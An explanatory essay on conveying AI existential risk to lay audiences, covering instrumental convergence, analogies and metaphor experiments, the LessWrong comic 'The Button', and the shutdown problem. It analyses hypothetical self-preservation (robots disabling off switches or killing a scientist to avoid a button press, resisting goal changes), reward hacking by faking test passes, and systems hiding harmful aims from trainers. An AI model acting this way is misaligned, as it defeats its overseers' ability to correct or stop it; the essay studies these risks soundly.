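# Explaining AI existential risk to general audiences: what comics, metaphors and analogies clarify and where they mislead

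## What argument is the public being asked to understand?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. For nearly two decades, researchers, writers and campaigners who take that possibility seriously have tried to explain it to people outside the field through talks, essays, comics, videos, parables and analogies. Many of these explanations rest on the same argument, that a capable AI system built for almost any purpose would have reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that purpose. The argument doesn't assume that the system is malicious or conscious.

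Writers on AI risk do not agree on what "existential" means. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, which Thorstad (2026) adopts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both advocates and critics switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential", and they propose reserving "existential" for extinction. The wider definition fits the argument better, because the argument also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to steer its own future.

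An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. By this definition, misalignment can be minor. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The argument for existential risk requires a much worse mismatch, and a reason to think that the mismatch would matter.

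### Goals and intelligence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values filing one, but people with very different lives all do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with whatever they do value.

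Bostrom used the example to object to the word "drives", which Omohundro (2008) had used for such shared instrumental goals in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper that set out much of this reasoning. Omohundro meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, but Bostrom objected that the word suggests an inner urge, of the kind that willpower sometimes resists. The argument involves only a calculation about means.

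Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on which final goal it could have. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a system could be very intelligent and use that skill to calculate digits of pi. A common first reaction, contrary to this thesis, is that a really intelligent machine would know better than to pursue a silly or harmful goal. In a 2024 newspaper interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

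The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. Bostrom allowed marginal exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal. He also argued that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts, including facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because a system might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully. Häggström (2018) nonetheless included moral realism, the view that objective moral facts exist, among the four directions from which he probed the theory for weaknesses in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*.

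### The argument in steps

Orthogonality leaves an AI system's final goal wide open. Instrumental convergence is the claim that one can predict something about its behaviour anyway. Laid out in order, with the logical steps marked apart from the bets about future systems, the reasoning is this:

1. The system has a final goal and chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal. *(Bet about how developers will build AI.)*
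2. The goal extends into the future, and the system could still do something for it later. *(Bet about the kind of goal.)*
3. After shutdown the system can do nothing more for its goal, so shutdown usually lowers the chance of success. *(Logic, given step 2.)*
4. The system is capable enough to work this out and to affect whether shutdown happens. *(Bet about capability.)*
5. The system therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown. *(Logic, given steps 1, 3 and 4.)*
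6. Nothing so far depends on what the goal is. Money, computing power, information and protection of the goal against alteration are also useful for most goals, so systems with very different final goals share reasons to pursue them. *(Logic, on the same assumptions.)*
7. In some real system these reasons outweigh everything else in its goals, it acts on them against people, and it succeeds to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. *(Several bets at once, and the largest.)*

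Thorstad objects most strongly to the move from step 6 to step 7. He distinguishes three claims, which are that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's formulation moves from the first claim to the second with the word "implying". Thorstad replies that an agent with several goals does not sacrifice all of them to one useful means. Money would help with many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

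Most full versions of the argument make their predictions explicit. Joe Carlsmith's, which Thorstad reproduces, predicts that by 2070 powerful agentic systems will be possible and affordable, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to make than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. It also predicts that some of these systems will seek power over humans, that the problem will scale to full disempowerment, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. The reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues also includes an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves itself in ever faster rounds. A listener can reject the intelligence explosion and still accept all six of Carlsmith's predictions.

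Even step 6 has exceptions. Bostrom noted that an agent might change its own final goal to make itself a credible partner in a deal, and that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire them or faces rivals of similar strength.

### A delivery robot and its switch

A numerical example makes the middle steps easier to check. Suppose a delivery robot is designed to score an outcome 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not, regardless of anything else. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way; otherwise, it always delivers. The robot can disable its off switch, which removes that risk but adds a 2% chance of a fault that ruins the delivery.

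| Choice | What can go wrong | Chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10% chance of switch-off | 90% |
| Disable the switch | 2% chance of a fault | 98% |

A robot that picks the option with the better chance of delivery disables the off switch. Its scoring gives no credit for survival itself, so it gains nothing by running after the delivery is done.

If the goal is a translated novel or a weeded garden instead of the parcel, and the risks stay the same, disabling the switch is still the better choice. This is a simple example of instrumental convergence. If success is worth some positive amount *V*, disabling the switch has an expected value of 0.98 × *V* and leaving it alone has 0.90 × *V*, so the choice doesn't depend on *V*. In general, if *q* is the chance of switch-off and *c* is the chance that disabling the switch causes failure, disabling it is better whenever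 *c* is smaller than *q*.

The conclusion reverses when tampering with the switch is more likely to stop the delivery than leaving it alone. If tampering carries a 12% risk of failure, the robot delivers 88% of the time after disabling the switch and 90% of the time otherwise, so it leaves the switch alone. At a 10% risk, the two options tie. The robot also leaves the switch alone if tampering carries a 2% risk but the chance of being switched off is only 1%.

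*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law might govern the interruption of AI agents, describes a more general result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley: agents that meet some conditions that seem modest often try to prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. One of those conditions, as Thorstad explains, is that the agent doesn't care about the tampering itself, only about what follows from it. The robot calculation tacitly makes the same assumption. Suppose the designers instead subtract a penalty *d* from the score whenever the robot touches its switch. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.98 − *d*, so any penalty above 0.08 makes the robot leave it alone. Whether designers can reliably build such a penalty into a capable system is part of what researchers call the shutdown problem.

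### Where the argument is open to dispute

The robot is assumed to maximise a goal, but real systems may not. An ordinary chess program searches through board positions, none of which represents its own power supply. Omohundro argued that capable systems would still drift towards pursuing goals consistently, because inconsistency wastes resources. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles burning fuel. But Bostrom himself pointed out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it expects nobody to exploit them.

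A better reply concerns what people will choose to build. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that optimisation must turn systems into perfect maximisers, but expects developers to make AI increasingly agentic because a system that carries out complex plans unaided can replace human labour. Developers already place language models inside larger programs that take an objective, draw up a plan and execute it. The robot's choice requires only a system that identifies the more effective option and tends to take it, not a perfect maximiser.

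A second objection is that an AI's goals may be bounded. In the standard example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to survive because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is "dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concedes that survival is useful in this case only until the errand is done, and attributes the danger to goals of broad scope. Bostrom argued that even a small goal could be a problem, because a system told to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made exactly 32. His reply works only if the system's goals include no penalty for further checking, and a modest penalty for using time or electricity would stop it. The objection therefore holds for many small tasks, but it is much weaker for open-ended ones, such as running a company or advancing a field of research, which people would most like capable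 agents to do.

The objection from deference is that training might give AI systems a lasting disposition to accept human correction. It is the most serious of the three objections because it would defeat the argument even for ambitious agents. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models one way this could work, with a robot that tries to serve a person's interests but is unsure what they are. Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 1 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. Acting at once has an average value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the robot first lets the person decide, and the person stops only the bad plan, the average is 0.8. The off switch is useful to the robot because the person's decision gives it information about the plan. This result depends on the person's judgement. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing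 a fully rational human never disables the switch, but a robot facing a human who makes mistakes defers only if it is uncertain, and may not defer even then.

Thorstad thinks ordinary training already helps to prevent AI systems from pursuing their goals in harmful ways. He told GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model available, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad grants that a system with harmful aims would have strong reason to hide them. *Deadly by Default*, a primer for general readers by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,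 explains that developers keep the systems that behave well in tests, but a system with the intended goal can look exactly like one that behaves well in pursuit of a different goal.

This dispute depends on what "most goals" means. If a machine can settle in any one of three states, one of which is "off", and the values 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to those states at random, "off" gets the highest value a third of the time. With ten other states, it does so only one time in eleven. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues is a much more careful version of this count. Thorstad objects that training does not assign values at random. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would produce a criminal, he argues, but it does not follow that the person only narrowly avoided becoming one. Tarsney answers that randomness here represents ignorance of an agent's goals. He finds some truth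 in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that without knowing the goals, one often cannot say which option gives more power. The prediction becomes firmer for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

### Understanding, persuasion and mobilisation

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, made the argument using a chess machine. If its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this and explaining it to friends, while adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to shout objections.

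The boy had understood the argument, in the sense that he could reproduce it. Coming to believe it is a separate outcome, persuasion, and acting on it, for example by writing to a legislator or joining a campaign, is a third, mobilisation. Any of the three can occur without the others. Thorstad can set out the argument premise by premise and remains unpersuaded. Tarsney defends part of it and says he is unsure how much weight the whole deserves. Someone may sign a petition because a famous scientist did, without knowing what an instrumental goal is. Surveys often record only one of the three. AI Impacts, a research group, published ten arguments for existential risk and asked readers to vote on whether they found each one compelling, which measures persuasion.

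A test of whether people understand the argument has to use a goal that the explanation never mentioned. For example, people could be asked why a system whose only goal is to keep a greenhouse at 21 degrees might have a reason to interfere with its own off switch. A good answer includes the instrumental step, which is that the controller cannot correct the temperature when it is off. "It is afraid to die" and "someone programmed it to survive" are wrong answers. A harder question is when the reason disappears, for instance when tampering is more likely to wreck the heating than a switch-off is to interrupt it. Someone who answers both questions correctly, but adds that no sensible engineer would give a greenhouse controller the means to touch its switch, understands the argument and rejects step 4.

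## How does an analogy explain, and how does it mislead?

People more often first meet the argument for AI risk through a comparison than through a list of premises. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has likened building very capable AI to inviting a superior alien species to serve humanity forever. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has likened an AI takeover to a nuclear war, which everybody loses, and Joe Carlsmith has suggested an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it is out. These comparisons can help listeners follow the reasoning about shutdown and resources, but they can also leave them with a vivid belief that the reasoning doesn't support.

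An analogy uses a familiar thing, the source, to explain an unfamiliar one, the target. In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out structure-mapping theory, an influential account of how people get from the source to the target. She distinguished attributes, which describe one thing by itself, from relations, which connect things. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, students have to ignore the sun's heat and colour and keep the relation in which small bodies circle a large one that attracts them. The nucleus corresponds to the sun because both have the same role in that relation, although they look nothing alike.

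According to Gentner, people prefer to match relations that are connected to each other, especially by cause and effect. Once they have matched a connected set, they carry over any other parts of it that are in the source but not yet in the target. This last step makes analogies useful because listeners work out something nobody has told them, but their conclusion is a guess.

Different analogies for the same thing can lead people to different conclusions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, mention earlier research in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether they pictured flowing water or a teeming crowd. Suppose an engineer adds a second resistor to a circuit, in parallel with the first. Someone who pictures water in a pipe may see the resistor as another obstruction and expect less current, while someone who pictures a crowd at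 a gate sees it as a second gate and correctly expects more.

### A mapped example

Suppose someone explains instrumental convergence with two campaign groups in the same town, one for a new bypass and one against it. Both raise money and recruit members, and both would resist being dissolved, because a dissolved group cannot campaign.

| Campaign groups (source) | AI systems (target) | Does it carry over? |
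|---|---|---|
| The groups have opposite aims | Systems may have very different final goals | Yes |
| Money and members help with either aim | Computing power and information help with most goals | Yes |
| A dissolved group cannot pursue its aim | A system that is off cannot pursue its goal | Yes |
| So each group has a reason to resist being dissolved | So each system has a reason to avoid shutdown | Yes; this is the intended inference |
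| The members are people with feelings | The system is conscious | No; surface feature |
| Paid staff want to keep their salaries | The system values its own survival | No; wrong relation |
| A court can dissolve the group anyway | People can always switch the system off | The comparison cannot settle it |

In a literal reading, someone takes a feature of the source as a claim about the target when the author meant it only as a picture. For example, a listener who concludes that AI systems must have feelings has carried over a surface feature, because the mapping doesn't depend on the members' feelings.

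The salaries cause a subtler error. Real organisations do sometimes resist closure because the staff need their jobs, so salaries are a plausible explanation for the same behaviour. But this explanation makes survival an end in itself, and the listener may then decide that an AI system would be harmless as long as nobody gave it a survival instinct. The mistake is hard to spot because the listener still predicts the right behaviour. A speaker can expose it by asking what the groups would do after the town had settled the bypass question for good. Groups that kept going only for their aim would no longer have a reason to continue, whereas staff who wanted to keep their salaries would look for a new cause. A speaker might also compare AI to organisations for other reasons. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, has compared AI to corporations because corporations consist of people and yet often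 pursue ends that are not a simple average of what those people want.

The analogy may not hold for the court, and a listener cannot know this unless the speaker mentions it. Members of a campaign group can rarely prevent a court from dissolving it, but whether a future AI system could prevent its own shutdown depends on its capabilities, which the story does not describe. Using two guerrilla armies instead would give the opposite impression with just as little support. It would help to add that a court can close a campaign group, but that whether people could always switch off a very capable AI system is a separate question.

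### Illustration and evidence

The campaign groups illustrate a claim about shutdown, and the argument for it would be just as strong if no campaign group had ever existed. An analogy serves as evidence when the speaker reasons that because AI resembles something in known ways, it will probably resemble it in others. The choice of comparison then matters a great deal, because a different one would have led to a different forecast.

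Cotra has also relayed a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The carers may do everything well and the animal may be charming, but as an adult it could still tear off someone's face. The comparison illustrates that friendly behaviour early on doesn't guarantee friendly behaviour later, but it is no basis for forecasting how AI will behave. People also raise golden retrievers from infancy, usually with much better results, and the comparison gives listeners no way to judge which animal AI resembles more.

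Critics of AI risk analogies argue that speakers often choose comparisons for the image they evoke, and that listeners come away with what feels like a credible model of AI when no such model exists. The popular comparisons also conflict with one another. Aliens would have aims of their own, a virus spreads without having any, and a nuclear weapon does nothing until a person launches it. Someone who finds all three convincing still has no consistent expectation of what an AI system would do.

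The critics also see a double standard. Cotra rejects the comparison of AI with Google Maps because engineers worked out what Google Maps should do and wrote code that does it, whereas nobody writes an AI system's behaviour that way. This is a good objection because it identifies a relation that doesn't carry over, but the comparison with human evolution needs the same scrutiny. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that natural selection optimised apes for passing on their genes, but the humans that resulted don't have that aim. Training an AI system for one goal might likewise produce a system that pursues another. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replies that people learn throughout their lives, so an ancestral human and a modern human are two systems trained separately, each in its own environment, rather than one trained system behaving differently in new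 surroundings.

To use analogies properly as evidence, a speaker would have to look for all the relevant cases, including those that weaken the argument, and count how often the feared outcome occurred. Suppose 4 of 20 comparable cases, or 20%, ended badly. A speaker who describes only two of those four will make disaster sound close to certain. Even an honest count depends on which cases the speaker considers comparable, and others may disagree with that choice.

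Defenders of these analogies reply that nobody can avoid using analogies, because even plain words carry associations. "System" suggests something orderly that somebody designed and operates. A "straightforward" extrapolation sounds safer than other kinds partly because of what people associate with moving straight ahead. Critics who expect AI to be born into human society, take on human roles and befriend people are describing something very like a child, and some of the reassurance comes from what listeners know about children. When a comparison is explicit, listeners can at least see what to question.

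Defenders add that a source can be judged only by the point it supports. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and students do not conclude that a field can be tied in a knot. A source close to the target may even be riskier. People know that they know nothing about aliens, but comparing future AI systems with today's chatbots could make people overconfident that the future systems will behave the same way.

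The critics are right that an analogy is not evidence. The fact that people cannot think without comparisons doesn't show that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a golden retriever. But analogies do help explain, as the defenders say. Detailed arguments alone may suit researchers, but most people need something concrete before a chain of abstract premises means much to them. Some defenders suggest meeting both concerns by offering analogies in pairs. A speaker can describe both the chimpanzee and the golden retriever, then explain what one would need to know about AI training to tell which is closer. This takes a few more sentences, but it directs attention to the open question of which comparison fits.

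### Do metaphors change what people conclude?

The worry that analogies mislead assumes that they affect judgement. The best-known experiments testing this used metaphors for crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Some read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus, but both groups saw the same statistics. In three of the five experiments, the researchers asked what the city should do and sorted the answers into law enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and less poverty. In the other two, people chose which issue to investigate further.

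| Experiment | How readers met the metaphor | Choosing enforcement: beast | Choosing enforcement: virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening phrase, plus matching verbs | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | The word alone, before a report without it | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | One word in the first sentence; choice of issue | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | One word in the last sentence; choice of issue | 31% | 36% |

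The third experiment suggests that having the word "beast" in mind is not enough to produce the effect. The fifth found no detectable effect when the metaphor came at the end, which suggests that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read after it. Very few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, only 3% identified it as an influence, and most pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), by the same two researchers, reported an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

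Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, did not find the effect. They followed up the 2013 experiments, in which people chose from five listed policies, and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced the metaphor later in the report. Their first three experiments, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, had about 250 people each. Those experiments could easily have missed a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026 people. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the averages were 1.05 for the "beast" version, 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word the report used.

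Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied the following year in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), which attributes the null result partly to one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. People had earlier rated this option at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but a new sample rated it at 37. After recoding it as reform, the two researchers reported a metaphor effect in both Steen and colleagues' large experiment and a new one of their own. This is weak support by itself, because they reclassified an answer in another team's data after the result was known. Their second new experiment is more persuasive. They dropped the disputed option, asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education, and again reported an effect.

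A German replication with 115 people did little to settle the question. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, call their result a success, but they got it by excluding the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally and by using a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. When they analysed the answers exactly as in the original study, the difference was not statistically significant.

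These experiments suggest that a single word can sometimes shift people's policy preferences, but the effect is fragile enough to depend on how researchers code one answer. Most readers also already have opinions about crime, and Steen and colleagues suggest that metaphors may matter more when people need them to understand a subject at all. AI risk may be such a subject, though experiments on crime cannot establish that. None of these researchers tested whether a metaphor helped people understand an argument; they measured preferences, which are closer to persuasion.

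### Metaphors in policy and in public

In law, an analogy can matter even if it changes nobody's mind, because courts and regulators use analogies to extend old rules to new things. *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. For example, calling AI a product points towards product safety rules, while comparing it with nuclear weapons draws attention to rivalry between states.

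Maas traces the influence of metaphors through five stages, from invention and academic study through the regulatory agenda and policymaking to legislation and court cases. In copyright lawsuits over AI image generators, for example, the plaintiffs called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of the artists' work. Others countered that a model is more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would favour the companies. In the United States, a chatbot treated as a kind of search engine might share online services' legal protection for other people's content. If a court instead treats the chatbot as a creator of content, its developer could be liable for what it produces.

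These cases show that lawyers and officials argue through metaphors, but it is harder to tell how much the metaphors change the outcome. A company has an interest in the comparison that limits its liability, and it might have won or lost on other grounds. Maas also notes that in the crime experiments, a majority still gave law-and-order answers under the virus metaphor, though a smaller one.

He recommends asking which other metaphors a speaker could have chosen and which features each one highlights and hides. He also writes that in some sense a metaphor cannot be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a regulator choosing between frames, but too lenient for someone explaining how AI works, because an analogy that leads most listeners to a false prediction has failed as an explanation.

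Anyone explaining AI also has to contend with the comparisons people already use. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ___ because ___". They surveyed about a thousand people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, in samples that matched the national population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by similarity of meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors.

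The most common metaphors for AI were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Some people offered a genie (4%), an animal (2%) or a god (1%). One person described AI as a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous. Fears of losing control were not prominent, but people were asked how AI works, not what might go wrong.

Comparisons with a teacher, a friend or an assistant became more frequent over the period, while those with a computer or a search engine declined. Cheng and colleagues also scored each answer automatically. They measured how human-like a metaphor made AI sound by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%.

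The scores are rough. "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, and a person who compares AI to a teacher may mean only that it answers questions. The overall drift towards human comparisons is more credible because the dominant metaphors moved in the same direction. People whose metaphors were warmer and more competent also trusted AI more. Demographics and AI use accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. The researchers surveyed different people each month and caution that they cannot tell from their data whether metaphors cause trust or trust shapes the metaphors.

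How people already picture AI is likely to affect what they find difficult in the argument about shutdown. Someone who thinks of AI as a search engine may not see how it could have a goal, while someone who thinks of it as a friend may accept that it has goals but assume they are kind.

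## Why did the comic "The Button" confuse its readers?

"The Button" is a comic about AI risk that its author posted on LessWrong, a forum where researchers and amateurs discuss the subject. At the turning point, a robot kills a human scientist. By the end, the solar system has become a "giant button-defense system", and the comic leaves open whether any humans survive.

One reader repeatedly asked the author what the button meant. This reader had spent 23 years in a research lab studying how brains learn and now worked full time on preventing misalignment. They admired the artwork, took the button for an off switch and suggested labelling it "shut down".

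The author replied that the button stood for whatever is opposed to the machine's final goal, or to the loss function that guides its behaviour, and summed up the idea as "The machine does not care about humans, it cares about the button." A loss function is a formula that scores how far a network's output falls short of what its trainers asked for. The author asked the commenter to imagine a person who trains an AI by pressing a button to start backpropagation, which calculates how each of the network's internal settings contributed to the error so that training can adjust them. After training, the AI goes on acting as though the button were still there, which the author compared to the way people behave towards death.

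This explanation confused the commenter further. If the button starts training, a robot that defends itself against the button must be trying not to learn anything new, and the commenter could see no reason why it would. The author replied that a judge who changes a verdict after an unexpected confession has received new information but has not, in the author's sense, learned anything. The commenter still could not tell why the robot had killed the scientist, because several reasons seemed possible and nothing indicated which one the author meant.

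The confusion arose partly because the commenter and the author used "learning" differently. The commenter counted finding out facts as learning, while the author meant only a change to the system's ultimate purpose. The courtroom example supports the commenter, because a judge who wants the right verdict has no reason to keep a confession out of court.

The author admitted that the core point had not come across and had already started revising the comic. The commenter advised explaining the idea in plain English for someone with no background, and placing that explanation at the moment of the killing.

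The commenter also argued that if an expert couldn't follow the comic after several tries, a non-expert certainly wouldn't. That is plausible, but nobody tested it on lay readers. An expert who has seen many versions of the argument can think of more possible meanings than a newcomer, who might take the button for an off switch, find the story clear and never learn that the author meant something else. A reader of another comic, *Demystifying “Alignment” through a Comic*, advised its author to find test readers from the intended audience and ask where they got bored or confused. For "The Button", one could also ask what would have happened to the robot if the scientist had pressed the button.

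### Four readings of the button

One possible answer is that the robot would have switched off. The killing then makes sense because the scientist could stop the robot from finishing its task, which is the same reason the delivery robot disabled its switch. The ending makes less sense, because once nobody can interrupt the robot, it should spend its resources on the task. A robot built to calculate digits of pi, for example, would fill the solar system with computers. It might keep some defences in case other people turned up, but it would have little reason to devote everything to guarding a switch that it could destroy.

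Another answer is that the robot would have lost points if the button were pressed, and it cares only about avoiding such penalties. It can do so by behaving well, as the scientist hopes, or by making sure that nobody can press the button. Suppose good behaviour still leaves a 5% chance that the scientist will disapprove of something and press it, and killing the scientist cuts the chance of a press to 1%. The robot would then kill the scientist. This also explains the ending, if the robot counts penalties far into the future and ignores the resources it uses to prevent them. It would use up another planet to reduce the chance of a press from one in a million to one in a billion. As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, a modest penalty for using resources would restrain it.

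One reader of *Demystifying "Alignment" through a Comic* objected that trainers who see an AI studying the buttons can select against that behaviour. That would work if the robot showed its interest in the button early, while the trainers were still in control, but not if it had learned to hide that interest.

If the button triggers learning, the robot has no general reason to resist. If the delivery robot's map is out of date and an update would raise its chance of delivering the parcel from 90% to 95%, the robot should welcome the update and might even press the button itself. The commenter pointed out that people who are wrong about a fact usually want to know the truth, because it helps with whatever they are trying to do. The killing and the ending don't fit this reading.

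The commenter made an exception for training that changes a system's goals. Suppose pressing the button would turn the delivery robot into one that waters gardens. The robot would be content with that afterwards, but it would no longer deliver parcels. It has to decide what to do before the button is pressed, while it still has its present goal, and by that goal the change is a loss. This explains the killing, although a capable robot might find it easier to behave as the scientist wished, so that the scientist saw no need to press the button. It does not explain the ending much better than the off switch did, because a robot that had protected its goal would go on to pursue it.

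Only the penalty reading accounts for both the killing and the ending, and it is the closest to the author's one-sentence summary. Labeling the button "shut down" would have made the killing clear to almost everyone, but it would also have made the ending stranger and removed the author's point about training. A line of dialogue at the moment of the killing could have worked better. For instance, the robot could have explained that every press counted against it and that a dead scientist couldn't press the button.

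The readings overlap in practice. A trainer's disapproval can be a penalty that triggers learning, which can change the system's goals. This may be why the author moved so easily between the loss function, backpropagation and a button that the robot tries to keep people from pressing. But to follow the plot, a reader has to know whether the robot is trying to avoid the penalty, the learning or the change in its goals.

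### Would a trained network still care about the button?

The author's explanation also depends on the claim that a network trained with the button will treat avoiding presses as its goal from then on. The author argued that networks do not learn their final goals, and that training only adjusts a network's parameters (its settings) to solve a fixed equation more precisely.

Suppose, for example, that a robot with a single adjustable parameter is equally likely to turn left or right at a junction, and its trainer wants it to turn left. It turns left, and the trainer gives it a reward of +1. REINFORCE, a simple method of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), then raises the probability of turning left from 50% to about 62%, if the learning rate, which scales each adjustment, is 1. If the robot had instead turned right and received −1, the method would have made exactly the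 same adjustment. Either way, the robot's future behavior changes without the robot needing to know that the trainer or the button exists.

The researcher Alexander Turner made a general argument along these lines in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He describes reward as chiseling patterns of thought into a network, and he denies that the network will come to value reward above all else. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza, for example, is a reward optimizer only if it would rather have the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. During training the two always come together, so an agent that values pizza and an agent that values reward can behave identically.

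According to Turner, the comic's author confused the trainers' formula with the network's goal. The formula stays fixed while the trainers use it, but it is outside the network. Any goal the network has depends on its parameters, which training changes. The author pointed out that a network trained on language produces nonsense if someone uses it to generate images. That example is about the network's abilities and doesn't show that its goals are permanent. Developers routinely train a network on one objective and then train it further on another.

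Turner later added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the more elaborate PPO. These methods adjust how likely each action is, as in the junction example, without a model that predicts the actions' results. The argument is much weaker for an agent that has such a model and picks the plan it predicts will earn the most reward, because that agent is designed to seek reward.

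How much this limit matters is disputed. According to the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do produce agents that aim at reward. The person asking wanted proofs or, failing that, experiments. In a separate discussion, another critic dismissed the methods Turner covers as largely obsolete and said that Anthropic's Claude models engage in reward hacking because language models do optimise reward. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want.

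The critic overstates the first point, since OpenAI used PPO to train the original ChatGPT. Reward hacking is also weaker evidence of reward-seeking than it looks. Suppose a coding model earns reward whenever its program passes a set of tests, and it learns to write programs that detect the tests and print the expected answers. The model may be aiming at reward, or it may have picked up a habit of making tests pass, which it would repeat for a customer who gives no reward. To tell the two apart, someone would have to offer the model a way to get reward without passing tests, as Turner's definition requires.

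The robot in the comic is therefore possible, but training would not necessarily produce it. A network trained by a scientist with a button might learn to avoid button presses, to value whatever the scientist was rewarding, or to follow a set of habits that do not amount to a goal. The author would need to explain why the robot learned to avoid presses.

### The shutdown problem

If the button is an off switch, the killing illustrates a problem that researchers have studied. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the aim as an AI that follows one goal until somebody presses the button and a different one afterwards. The second goal would presumably be to shut itself down, along with any tools or other systems it has made.

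The difficulty is in how the AI compares the two goals. Suppose it scores 10 for finishing its work and 3 for shutting down on request. It loses 7 points if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the designers raise the score for shutting down to 12, the AI gains 2 points when the button is pressed, so it has a reason to press the button itself or alarm people until they press it.

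Setting both scores at 10 removes both reasons only as long as the AI expects to finish. If the work goes badly and the AI now expects to score only 4, it would score more by being shut down than by continuing. The designers would have to keep adjusting the shutdown score to match what the AI expected to get by continuing.

Soares and colleagues examined this approach in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that set out the problem formally. They wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button and neither prevents nor causes a press. The agent should also keep its shutdown mechanism working and build the same behaviour into any new system it makes. An agent that is perfectly indifferent to the button fails to meet these additional requirements. If a wire to the button comes loose and fixing it would lower the agent's score by a hundredth of a point, the agent leaves the wire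 alone because it gains nothing from a working button. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they considered had been shown to meet all the requirements.

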